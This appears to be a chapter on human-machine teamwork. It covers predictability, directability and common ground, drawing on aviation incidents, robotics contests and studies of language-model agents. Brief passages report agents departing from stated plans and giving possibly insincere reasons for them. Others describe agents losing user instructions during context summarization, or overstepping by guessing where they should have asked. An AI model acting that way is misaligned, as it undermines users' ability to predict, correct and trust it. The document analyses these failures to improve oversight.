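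A machine needs equivalent information about the people it works with. A warning that pilots welcome during a quiet cruise may be harmful while they are dealing with a fire. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz addressed this problem with expected utility calculations, which weigh the likely benefit of a message against the disruption of interrupting the user. The calculation is only as good as the program's estimate of what the user is doing, so managing attention also depends on how well the machine can predict people.

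### Machines that adapt to their users

The obvious solution, a machine that learns its user's habits and adjusts to them, becomes less predictable as it adapts. Klein and colleagues expected this to make users reluctant to adapt in return.

Suppose a heater's owner has learned to set the dial to 22 to keep the room at 20 degrees. The heater then detects its own error and corrects it without notifying her. It is now more accurate, but the room is too hot because the dial is still set two degrees high. She turns the dial down to 20. If the heater has also been learning from her settings, it may treat this as a preference for a cooler room and change again. Each is now adjusting to the other's past behavior. After a few rounds, the owner's best policy may be to leave the dial alone until the heater stops changing.

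Christoffersen and Woods claim that joint systems often work because people adapt to their machines. If so, the trade-off is more serious, because a machine that discourages people from adapting removes part of what keeps the system working. It would have to cooperate much better to make up for the loss.

Klein and colleagues add that the mechanism that adjusts the machine will have limits of its own. The user then has to predict both what the machine will do and when it will change how it does it. External policies that restrict the machine's actions can keep some of its behaviour predictable while the rest adapts.

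Klein and colleagues argue for the trade-off but do not measure it. It is probably weak where people do not need to plan around what changes, as when a dictation program learns to spell a doctor's unusual surname. It matters most where users have already learned to compensate for the machine, or have to act before they can see what it has done.

### Can people predict a language model?

A language model adapts far more than the machines of 2004 did. Its answer can change with the wording of a question or with what the user said earlier, so people can't learn to predict it as they would a heater. Developers hope that a model's explanations of its answers will help.

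Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its answers help people predict how it will answer similar questions. They took 50 yes/no questions that require some reasoning and slightly altered each one in seven ways. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. Participants saw the original question and the model's answer, then guessed how the model would answer the altered question, regardless of what they thought the right answer was. In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation of its original answer.

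Hong and Roth found that participants predicted the model's answers more accurately with the explanations than without. The reasons participants wrote for their guesses also suggested that the explanations helped. The size of the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the questions. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the explanations came in the second phase.

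Hong and Roth also had language models predict the answers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this increase may be misleading, because the models could respond that there was too little information to infer an answer, and explanations may simply have led them to guess more often. Explanations that set out the reasoning step by step helped no more than justifications written after the answer.

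*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that explanations help one model predict another. A separate predictor model read a model's answer and explanation, then predicted its response to a related question. Every tested model's explanations contained useful information, some of which was unavailable to an outside observer. Berger and colleagues' findings on joint decisions suggest that people might make better use of this information with practice and feedback.

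Newer models are right more often than GPT-4, which makes them easier to predict for anyone who already knows the correct answer. But people mostly ask a model about things they don't know.

Predicting an agent's actions is harder than predicting a single answer. An agent that edits software or plans a trip takes many steps, and each may depend on the result of the one before. If a person could predict each step with 90% accuracy, and the errors were independent, she would predict all ten steps of a task correctly only about 35% of the time. She doesn't always need to predict every step, but she does need to know about those that are hard or impossible to undo.

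A stated plan could help her as a moving map helps a pilot, but neither of these studies tested plans. The runway case suggests that a plan is not enough, because the flight computer began with a plan the pilot had entered himself and then changed it without a clear signal. An agent's plan helps its partners only if the agent follows it or tells them promptly when it departs from it. The reasons an agent gives for its plan may also be insincere.

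### Can a language model predict people?

Language models can predict what a person will say somewhat better when they have information about that person. *Before You Say It* (2026) tested such predictions in everyday conversations, using records collected over time. Another language model scored the predictions. The average score was 0.463 without personal information, 0.502 with the person's past conversations, and 0.597 with patterns extracted from the person's behaviour. Forty human raters compared the methods on 200 situations and ranked them in much the same order. The improvement was uneven, since scores varied far more between individual predictions than between methods.

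A machine partner also has to predict how people will react to it. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each participant played a six-round game with each of five AI agents instructed to display different personalities. Participants could talk with the agent before each round and then chose whether to cooperate or defect. They cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one. When language models predicted these choices, their predictions followed what participants said they would do but barely changed from one agent to another.

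The models therefore omitted much of what makes predictability mutual, which is that each party's behaviour depends on the other's. A short game with artificial personalities is very different from flying an aircraft, and an agent that can ask about its partner's intentions already has an advantage over the flight computer that deleted the altitude limits. But people's stated intentions don't fully predict their actions, because they may change their minds once they see what the agent does.

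## Directability, or the ability to redirect a partner

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) defines directability as the ability to deliberately change a partner's actions as conditions and priorities change. A person needs it when a machine is about to do the wrong thing. Christoffersen and Woods paired directability with observability as the two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Neither is much use without the other. If the flight computer drops a pilot's altitude limits, he has to notice the change and be able to restore the limits in time.

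### Stopping, taking over and obeying

Switching off a machine stops its work but doesn't redirect it. If an autopilot is turning towards the wrong beacon, a pilot can stop the turn by disconnecting it, but he then has to fly the aircraft while he finds the mistake. Pilots told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn about the automation was when to switch it off, probably because they found it hard to correct in any other way.

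Full manual control has the opposite fault, since it lets a person change anything the machine does but leaves her with all the work. Someone who steers a humanoid robot joint by joint can make it pick up a cup, but she has to concentrate on moving each joint. Directability lies between the two because it lets a person change the one thing that is wrong and leave the rest of the work to the machine.

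Directability also differs from obedience. The autopilot at Strasbourg followed its crew's commands, but the crew still didn't get the descent they wanted. A partner can also be directable without obeying every order. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The person needs the dog to get around, and so also needs to control where it goes. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command that would take their owner in front of a car, but the owner still chooses the destination and can change it at any corner.

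For Johnson and his co-authors, directing a partner includes giving commands, suggestions, guidance and even information that the speaker expects to change what the listener does. For example, telling a driver that the bridge is closed redirects him as surely as telling him to turn left.

### Who directs whom

Klein and colleagues require people in a joint activity to be "mutually directable", but the fourth of their ten challenges for machines requires only that agents be directable. Johnson and colleagues noticed the omission and defined directability so that each party can direct the others and be directed by them. They also suggested that the seventh challenge, goal negotiation, could count as a kind of mutual directability, because it requires an agent to make its current and possible goals known so that others can discuss them.

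The difference matters less if one separates influence from authority. Machines already redirect people, as the ground warning did when it made the pilots at Cali pull up, and few people would want to remove that influence. The two-way definition doesn't require giving a machine the final say. A designer can let an agent warn, object and propose a different plan while leaving the decision with a person. Klein and colleagues don't explain why they dropped the word "mutually", but in 2004 the pressing problem was automation that people could not control.

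Two-way directability also depends on the machine's internal design. In an earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues point out that one partner can help only if the other is able to accept the help. An operator may know that a path is muddy, but she can't use this knowledge to help a robot whose route planner can't take it as input. Adding a better screen to a finished planner will not solve this.

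### Policies enforced outside the agent

Bradshaw's group developed a way to direct agents regardless of how they work internally. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues describe policies as a way to regulate the parts of a system while it runs, without changing their code or needing their cooperation. The group's software for writing and enforcing policies is called KAoS. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues applied it to robots in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*.

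Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot and a policy that no robot may enter an operating theatre without approval from the nurse in charge. This invented example follows the group's design.

1. The robot's planner finds that the shortest route to the pharmacy runs through a theatre, and issues a command to go in.
2. Enforcement software, which is separate from the planner, receives the command before the motors do. It checks what kind of agent is acting, what it wants to do, where, and whether the nurse has given approval.
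3. It finds no approval and blocks the command.
4. A capable planner now picks another corridor, while a simple one just waits at the door. The robot stays out of the theatre in both cases.
5. If the nurse gives her approval, the same command goes through. If the hospital later turns the theatre into a storeroom, a manager deletes the policy and nobody has to touch the planner.

KAoS expresses policies in OWL, a language for describing categories and the relations between them. The software can therefore apply a rule about robots to a new cleaning machine as soon as someone registers the machine as a robot. Policies can also require an agent to act, for example by notifying whoever gave it a job when the job is finished. Designers can use such policies to impose one of the duties of the Basic Compact on a program that has no internal representation of the compact.

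According to Klein and colleagues, policies let people set bounds based on how competent they think an agent is in a particular situation, and correct a badly performing agent immediately. But a policy can correct only the mistakes it can describe. The delivery robot might obey the rule and still park across the theatre door. A policy also limits what an agent may do without telling it what to do instead, so it can't by itself send the robot to a different ward. Policies are best suited to limits that people want to keep whatever else they change.

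### A scale of independence

Most engineers have thought about the division of control in terms of levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed these levels in 1978, in a study of remotely operated underwater robots. Later authors condensed their three-page table into a list of ten:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
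| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

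Sheridan and Verplank knew that they could not build a fully autonomous robot for such demanding work, but they wanted some of the benefits of autonomy. They intended the table for a single elementary decision. Other researchers applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that a single scale can't represent what people and machines need from each other. One reason is that "autonomy" has two meanings. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a task without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room without assistance, whereas NASA's engineers tightly controlled the Mars rover. A computer at level 6 may be able to do every part of the job but act only when a person asks it to. The level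 number doesn't show that this computer is fully self-sufficient or that it isn't self-directed at all.

The order of the levels is also doubtful. A computer that shortlists options for a person ranks low, but if the person can't find out what the options are any other way, it may have more power over the outcome than a higher-ranked computer that starts a trivial action by itself.

The most telling gap for directability is at level 6. In the fuller description, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but stopping is not among the functions listed for either party. The omission is easy to miss because the list treats work as a sequence in which one party finishes before the other begins, when in fact the person has to watch the computer while it acts.

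Johnson and colleagues rewrote this level as a table of what each party depends on the other for. To approve an action, the person needs the computer to supply the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and some measure of its confidence. The computer needs the person's approval and any constraints on the activity. The row for selecting an action shows that when a designer lets the computer choose without being asked, the computer moves up the scale, but the person no longer sees the options and loses the chance to state a preference.

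According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), David Kaber and Mica Endsley both defended the levels of automation against critics in 2018. They argued that the levels give "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning, show the various ways a team can share control of a function, and let researchers study systematically how automation affects workload, awareness and performance. They are right about research, since an experimenter who varies automation needs a way to describe the variation. Johnson's group itself used Sheridan and Verplank's levels to rank the agents in its main experiment. The levels are less useful to a designer, who needs to know what to build, because two machines at the same level can differ completely in whether a person can correct them.

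### Coactive Design

In Coactive Design, the group's alternative, the designer asks how the parties will depend on each other, rather than how independent a machine should be, and then builds whatever those relationships need. Some dependencies are hard: the work can't be done without help, as when a robot can't open a door. Others are soft: help would make the work faster or more reliable, as when one partner warns another to watch her step. Johnson and colleagues thought that good teams differed from great ones mainly in how they handled soft dependencies, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

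Each relationship creates requirements for observability, predictability and directability. One example is a robot built by Terry Fong, whose 2001 thesis influenced the method. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. For observability, the person had to be able to see the obstacle. For directability, the answer had to change what the robot did, and for predictability, the person had to be able to count on the robot to ask before it went on.

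Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough information for the relationships they have chosen to support, rather than maximise these properties. Too much information can be as harmful as too little.

The analysis starts with a table. The designer divides the job into steps, lists what each step requires, and gives every possible arrangement of the team its own set of columns, one for the party that performs the step and others for those that could help. Colours record the assessment:

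| Colour | Party performing the step | Party that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Must help for the step to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

If the performer is marked green and the helper red, the performer has to work independently. The designer has more options when both are marked yellow, because either party can do the step and each can assist the other.

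### Picking up a hose

IHMC used the method for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run in 2013 by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each team remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had 28 powered joints. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The analysis of the first part, picking up the hose, included these steps:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the designers did |
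|---|---|---|---|
| Take the steps towards the hose | Has to do it alone | Can contribute little | Worked hard on the walking software |
| Recognise the hose | Can't | Can do it easily from the video | Let the operator mark the hose for the robot |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Check the grasp | Can't | Can, with the right view | Gave the operator a view from any angle |

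In the first row, the operator can't help because DARPA delayed all signals by at least half a second, which is too long for an operator to keep a walking robot from falling. The team could therefore use the table to see where it had no alternative to good automation.

The second row led the team to the opposite decision. They could have written software to recognise the hose, but didn't expect it ever to do this as well as a person. Instead, the operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose to plan its steps and grasp. If the robot's estimate of its own position was slightly off, the virtual hose drifted away from the camera image. The operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. Over five runs of the task, operators made 34 such corrections.

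For the third row, the designers built a virtual arm that showed where the robot's arm would go before it moved. The virtual arm turned from green to red if the robot's arm couldn't reach the position. Operators used it for 99% of arm commands. For the other 1% they controlled individual joints, and the team estimated that three of the five runs would have failed without that option, so its rare use would have been a bad reason to remove it.

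The last row mattered most when the team tried to automate the whole grasp. The team recorded a successful sequence of actions as a script and had the robot play it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the script did not let the operator check it either. The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time and see each action in advance. She could now spot a bad grasp, but she could only abort and start a new script. In the third version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step.

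The five hose runs in the contest used 50 scripts, and only half of the scripts ran without intervention. Operators paused the scripts about nine times per run and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time by trying again or using another method. These counts are the paper's most direct evidence for the value of redirection, since the team would have had to abandon or redo a lot of work if it could only stop a script.

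### Did more autonomous agents make better teams?

The group had tested its argument against autonomy in an earlier experiment. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, had 24 students at Delft University of Technology play a computer game with a software partner. Player and partner searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. They could not see each other, or any block outside the room they were in. Each student played with four versions of the partner:

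- The first needed a command for every small action, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
- The second combined these actions, so that one command sent it to a room and through the door.
- The third could search for a colour by itself, but the student still chose which colour to find or deliver.
- The fourth needed only the command to achieve the goal and then did everything alone.

The partner never made a mistake in its task, so the researchers could rule out failures caused by trusting a faulty machine. It communicated only that it had finished a task.

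As the partner became more autonomous, students found it less demanding to work with but harder to follow and anticipate. Both trends were far stronger than chance would explain. With the fourth version, the two players wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour, and the partner blocked the student's way into rooms much more often than the other versions did. Ten blocks were lost altogether, five with the fourth version. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of students chose the third version and 17% the fourth.

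The result for speed is much weaker. Teams were fastest on average with the third version, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of the students were faster with some other version than with the fourth, but this is close to what chance would produce. If all four versions had been equally good, about 75% of the students would have had their best time with one of the other three, which is only two students fewer.

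The experiment also can't separate the effects of autonomy from those of silence. The fourth partner chose its own blocks but never told the student which one it had chosen, and the student had no command for changing that choice. The researchers left out this support on purpose to see what happens when designers neglect it. They showed that an independent and uncommunicative partner gets in the way. They would need a fifth version to test whether an equally independent partner would still get in the way if it announced its plans and accepted corrections.

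A smaller study suggests what such a partner should talk about. In *RT4T* (2015), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues watched twelve people play the same game in teams of two to eight and talk freely. About 60% of what the players said was soft help, which they could have finished the game without, such as where a colour was or that someone had just picked up a block. When the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress reports took over from other kinds of message. The teams were all human, and the study counted messages without testing whether they improved the result, but people rarely put that much effort into talk they find useless.

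### What the robotics contests can show

IHMC won the Virtual Robotics Challenge with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. The twenty-six qualifying teams, from eight countries, each attempted five versions of three tasks, with half an hour for each attempt. DARPA limited the data that teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots. IHMC chose to use more of this allowance to keep the operator involved, but still scored 95 on the contest's measure of saved data, against 99 for Worcester. IHMC came second in the later rounds with physical robots, in 2013 and 2015.

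A contest does not show why the winner won, because the teams differed in their programmers, operators, practice and walking software as well as their design method. IHMC's and Worcester's robots each fell 12 times, so IHMC's lead over Worcester did not come from falling less often. But the robots of the other seven ranked teams each fell between 16 and 29 times, and better walking could explain much of IHMC's lead over them. A fair test would give several teams the same robot and software and teach the design method to half of them.

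Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without Coactive Design. They claim that the method makes such inventions repeatable, but a single victory by the method's inventors can't establish that. The contest does show that a robot can perform very well with a person closely involved, even under rules meant to favour autonomy. Less human help therefore doesn't always make a robot perform better, though robots in 2013 needed a lot of help.

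### Redirecting AI agents in mid-task

People can use ordinary words to redirect an agent built on a language model. A user can tell a coding agent to leave one file alone and finish the rest, without looking for the right mode or waiting for a programmer to add a command. In this respect, such agents are far more directable than a flight computer or the fourth partner in the block game.

A correction also has to take effect in time and apply to work already done. If the agent reads new messages only between steps, it may complete the step that the user wanted to prevent. If a user changes the date of a trip after the agent has booked the hotel, the agent needs to change the booking as well as the plan, or tell her that it can't. Stopping the agent at that point would still leave her with a room booked for the wrong night.

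The instructions that she did not change can also get lost, as the altitude limits did in the flight computer, though a language model agent loses them for a different reason. The agent works from a text that contains the user's instructions and a record of what it has done so far, and it can use only a limited amount of text at once. In a long task, the software around the model may replace older text with a summary, and an instruction such as "don't contact any customers" can drop out without anyone noticing. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives ten summaries is only about 60%.

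Engineers can protect some instructions by enforcing them outside the model, as KAoS does. An agent without access to the email system can't write to customers, however much of the conversation it has lost. This works only for limits that software can check, and not for a request to keep the report suitable for beginners, which the agent has to remember and interpret at every step. For requests like this, the user can ask the agent after each major correction to list the instructions it is still following, much as ASRS advised pilots to recheck every restriction after changing a route. The list may be incomplete, and checking it adds to the work of coordination.

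Most experiments on people working with AI, including nearly all of those in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, test only how well people accept or reject an answer. To measure directability, researchers have to change the request while the agent is working. They can then score whether the agent adopts the change, whether it keeps the instructions that still apply, and how much of the user's time the correction takes. A natural baseline is an agent that the user can only stop and restart, because the ability to redirect an agent adds little if it is no easier than starting over.

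## Common ground and how it breaks down

Someone who redirects a partner mid-task relies on the partner to understand the new instruction as intended. Instructions leave much out, and the partner fills the gaps from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Klein and colleagues considered common ground perhaps the most important basis for mutual predictability. They took the idea from Clark's theory of conversation and applied it to cockpits, operating theatres and command posts.

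### Clark's three parts of common ground

Klein and colleagues begin with an exchange between two anaesthetists during a brain operation. While the senior one was out of the room, the patient's heart rate dropped, and the trainee corrected it and overshot. The senior anaesthetist returned, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating too fast. The trainee answered, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic", meaning too slow.

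Clark divides common ground into three parts, and the exchange depends on all of them. The first, initial common ground, is what people bring to the activity, such as the anaesthetists' knowledge that a fast heart is less dangerous than a slow one in this operation. The second is the events so far, which the two men knew differently because the senior anaesthetist had missed the drop. The third is the current state of the activity, which both could read from the monitors. The trainee used the first and third parts to repair the second in a few words.

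Klein and colleagues define common ground as a process in which people keep testing, updating and repairing what they understand of one another. They reject the idea that a team should give all its members the same information. The anaesthetists knew different things when they spoke, but the trainee only had to notice what his colleague had missed. Differences in training and duties can even improve a team's decisions, because its members have to reconcile their views.

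How much people need to check their understanding depends on their purpose. Friends who are chatting accept a nod, while two people negotiating a contract check each other's wording. People check until they understand each other well enough for the next step, a threshold called the grounding criterion, and later repair any misunderstandings that cause trouble. This also deals with a practical difficulty in Levesque and colleagues' account of mutual belief, since nobody can check an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

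Klein and colleagues add that people lose common ground even while they build it, because they see different things and interpret them differently. If so, no briefing or document can prevent every misunderstanding, and a team has to keep looking for signs of misunderstanding.

### The joint action ladder

Clark's joint action ladder describes what has to happen before a message does its work. Klein and colleagues explain it with an e-mail between two authors who are writing a paper together:

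| Rung | What the recipient has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | Notice that the message has arrived | A virus has disabled his e-mail |
| Perceive | Read what it contains | He glances at the topic and never reads the details |
| Understand | Grasp what the sender meant | He takes a word in a different sense |
| Act | Reply, or do what the message calls for | He can't open the attachment |

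People can usually infer from success at a higher rung that the lower ones succeeded too. If the recipient replies that he agrees and is free tomorrow afternoon, the sender knows that he noticed and read the message, and can be fairly sure that he understood it. Clark calls this downward evidence. Inferring upwards is risky because each rung can fail after the one below has succeeded. A sent message may go unread, and a reader may misunderstand it.

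Downward evidence has a weakness too, because an action is good evidence of understanding only if someone who had misunderstood would have acted differently. In another of Klein and colleagues' examples, Klein asked an associate, Veronica, to send a colleague the presentation he had given in Scotland, so that the colleague could repeat it in Vienna. She sent the slides. Klein had used "presentation" to include the handouts for an exercise as well, and he discovered the misunderstanding only the day before his colleague was due to leave.

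### The fuel leak

Klein and colleagues call the most typical failure the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It has four steps:

1. One person believes that another knows something.
2. The other doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he is supposed to.
3. He therefore doesn't ask.
4. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation that he knows.

From then on, the first person uses a false assumption to interpret everything the other does. His explanations for whatever doesn't fit take him further from the truth, until something happens that he can't explain.

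In one flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. Such leaks are rare, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make the wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer answered, "No." The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

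When the captain and the flight engineer watched the recording afterwards, they thought they knew who was to blame. The first officer asked to see it again. He explained that the aircraft had been handling badly, and that he had been so busy keeping it level that he lost track of their discussion. He had assumed they already knew about the leak, and because he was managing to keep the aircraft level, he didn't think he was having trouble.

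The captain assumed that the first officer knew why he was asking. The first officer didn't know, and had no reason to think he was missing anything, so he didn't ask what kind of trouble the captain meant. The captain then mistook the first officer's answer about the pilot for a report on the aircraft. The first officer also wrongly assumed that the others had accepted that there was a leak, so he saw no need to mention the handling, which would have corrected the captain's mistake.

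The first officer gave this account after his colleagues had begun to blame him, so he had a motive to make his answer sound reasonable. A single case also can't show how common the failure is. Klein and colleagues say that confusion over who knows what is frequent, but they don't count cases. Their stronger evidence is that the same steps appear in very different kinds of incidents.

One of these was a real flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next centre put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed because he assumed, wrongly, that the controllers there knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was looking after about 30 other aircraft, thought the matter was settled. The storms trapped the aircraft, and when it ran low on fuel the crew had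 to fly through them to reach the only usable airport. Pilots made the same error after the runway change that made a flight computer drop its altitude limits, when they saw no message and assumed the limits were still there.

Teams often try to prevent such failures by having people report back what they have understood. Klein and colleagues doubt that this works in general. Veronica would have listed what she was sending only if she had wondered whether it was enough, and in that case she would have asked. They think it would have helped more if Klein had explained his purpose. If she had known that the colleague was going to run the whole programme again, she could have noticed that the slides didn't cover it.

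### One picture for everyone

The American military tried to create common ground with a "common operating picture", a single map showing friendly and enemy forces, aircraft and terrain to everyone in a command post. During an exercise, a brigade commander heard by radio of a critical event and saw it appear on the large screen. He couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he radioed the man and pointed it out. In the view of Klein and colleagues, the commander was doing an aide's job because the display had removed the feedback he needed. When one person tells another something, the reply shows whether it was heard and understood, but the display didn't show who had noticed the event.

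Some other shared views do help. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), reviews experiments in which one person guided another through a practical job. In a bicycle repair study, pairs who worked side by side finished about 25% faster than remote pairs, and a video link gave no significant advantage over sound alone. But in a puzzle task, pairs needed fewer words and performed better when the person giving instructions could see the other's work area. Unlike the brigade's map, which showed the situation, this view showed what the partner did about it, which is evidence from the top of the ladder.

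### What common ground saves

All this checking adds to the coordination cost, which Klein and colleagues illustrate with a relay race. Four runners usually cover 400 metres with three handovers. Twenty-four runners would each be fresher, but the time lost in 23 handovers would outweigh the gain. Teams also lose time when one member waits for another to finish, when some members haven't heard about a change of direction and continue in the old one, and when nobody can tell which of several people or machines caused a problem.

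Common ground reduces the effort of coordinating because it lets people leave things out. When a relay runner calls "stick", the runner ahead knows to reach back for the baton. Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs measured this effect in 1986 by having one person describe the order of a set of abstract figures to a partner, who couldn't see that order and had to arrange a matching set. Over repeated trials, the pairs used shorter descriptions and fewer turns because they had settled on names for the figures.

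Building common ground also takes time, so it should save at least as much time later. If a 20-minute briefing saves 30 seconds on each later exchange, it takes 40 exchanges to recover the time spent. A surgical team easily reaches that number, but someone with a single question never will. Memory matters in a machine partner partly because a user whose assistant forgets everything between sessions has to repeat the briefing each time.

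Machines can also add to the coordination work people must do to get the information they need. Klein and colleagues mention physicians who had to watch a computer monitor for thirty seconds to see how a patient had responded to an anaesthetic, and who had to trick the system into showing the measurements they wanted.

### What the route planner lacked

Finding the "least confusing" route, which the planners of 2004 could not do, depends on all three of Clark's parts of common ground. The planner would have needed to take into account what the traveller knew of the area, her wrong turn at a certain roundabout last week, and perhaps the fact that it was now dark. The traveller might not think to mention these things unless asked.

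A language model can ask for clarification, but the first studies found that models mostly guessed when they should have asked.

### How often language models check

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how people and GPT-3.5 use three "grounding acts": asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what someone has said. They took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages.

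The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's messages to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, while the model did so in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and the model never did.

Part of the cause seems to be training models on people's preferences between answers. Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model this way and found that the more of this training it received, the less its grounding acts matched those of the human speakers. In the training data, 14% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. People comparing two single answers tend to choose the one that addresses the task immediately, even if a question would have led to a better result later.

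Telling the model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human rate, but they still often came where a person would not have asked one. Good grounding requires judging when a question is worth asking, and the instruction did little to improve that judgment.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes real conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. In a comparison dataset where people played the assistant, users asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistants did. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

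Their best-known figure, that people clarify three times as often as language models, compares users, who sought or offered clarification in 6% of turns, with models, which did so in 2%. Human assistants also did so in only 2% of turns, so the figure is weak evidence that models clarify too little. Users had to correct or reword an earlier request in roughly a fifth of their turns with models, far more often than with human assistants, which suggests that the models needed to ask more. A second such failure was also more likely after a first. In WildChat, 12% of conversations began to go wrong at the first opportunity, and 30% of those went wrong again at the next turn. Some of this may be because a difficult request remains difficult whatever the model does.

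The same team built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Each request calls for a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a direct answer, and a model scores a point for giving the right kind of response. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23%, worse than the 33% expected by chance. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that needed one. A small open model reached 54% when a separate program predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted it to ask a question about those.

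RIFTS probably exaggerates the fault. One of its requests that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would rather get a list of common causes at once than answer a question first. After a wrong guess in a chat, the user only has to read a little and send another message. A wrong guess does much more harm when an agent books the hotel or deletes the files before the user sees what it assumed. The tested models are also old by now, and some later products begin by asking the user to clarify the request. Poelitz and colleagues mention Copilot Researcher as an example.

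### Forty people and a puzzle

Asking questions is only a means to mutual understanding, so Poelitz and colleagues designed a task that a pair can't complete without it. A Helper sees a pattern of four tiles. A Worker has 24 tiles, many of them similar, and must reproduce the pattern from the Helper's written instructions. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same tiles in new arrangements, so that partners who built up common ground would improve.

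Forty people recruited online each worked with GPT-4.1. Half played the Helper and half the Worker, and in half the pairs the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress. The researchers counted exact matches and words, tracked how each partner referred to the tiles, and had another language model label questions, repairs and acceptances.

Pairs with the shared view produced significantly more correct patterns, but neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles. Pairs without the shared view asked and corrected less, and mostly accepted what their partner wrote, whereas human pairs in earlier studies had compensated for the missing view by asking and correcting more.

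The conversations suggest why. One person playing the Worker placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board, then moved on to the next tile. In another pair, the person told the model to rotate a tile and had to repeat the instruction when the tile came up in the next puzzle. The model also kept describing a tile in full after the person had shortened its name to "the checkerboard".

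People did most of the adapting. When the model played the Worker, it mentioned the identification numbers its software used for the tiles, and some people began to use them too. This shortened their messages, but they had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. This is a new form of coordinative asymmetry, because people took on the extra work of using the machine's terms even though it could follow ordinary language.

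The study tested no human pairs, so its comparison with people relies on older experiments, many of which used speech instead of typing. Only ten people took part in each combination of role and view, which makes it hard to detect modest learning. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings concern only GPT-4.1, and newer models may keep track of a puzzle much better.

### When the record outlives the agreement

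A better memory seems the obvious remedy for a partner that forgets corrections. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, examined three teams, including their own. Two had given their AI agents a large shared store of records, while the third, a machine learning team, had its knowledge scattered across chat channels, slides, code repositories and personal notes. Lindley and colleagues interviewed and observed four members of a scientific team analysing biological data. They also ran a workshop and interviews with seven members of the machine learning team, and documented their own workspace from March to October 2026. They analysed what people said and did but did not measure performance.

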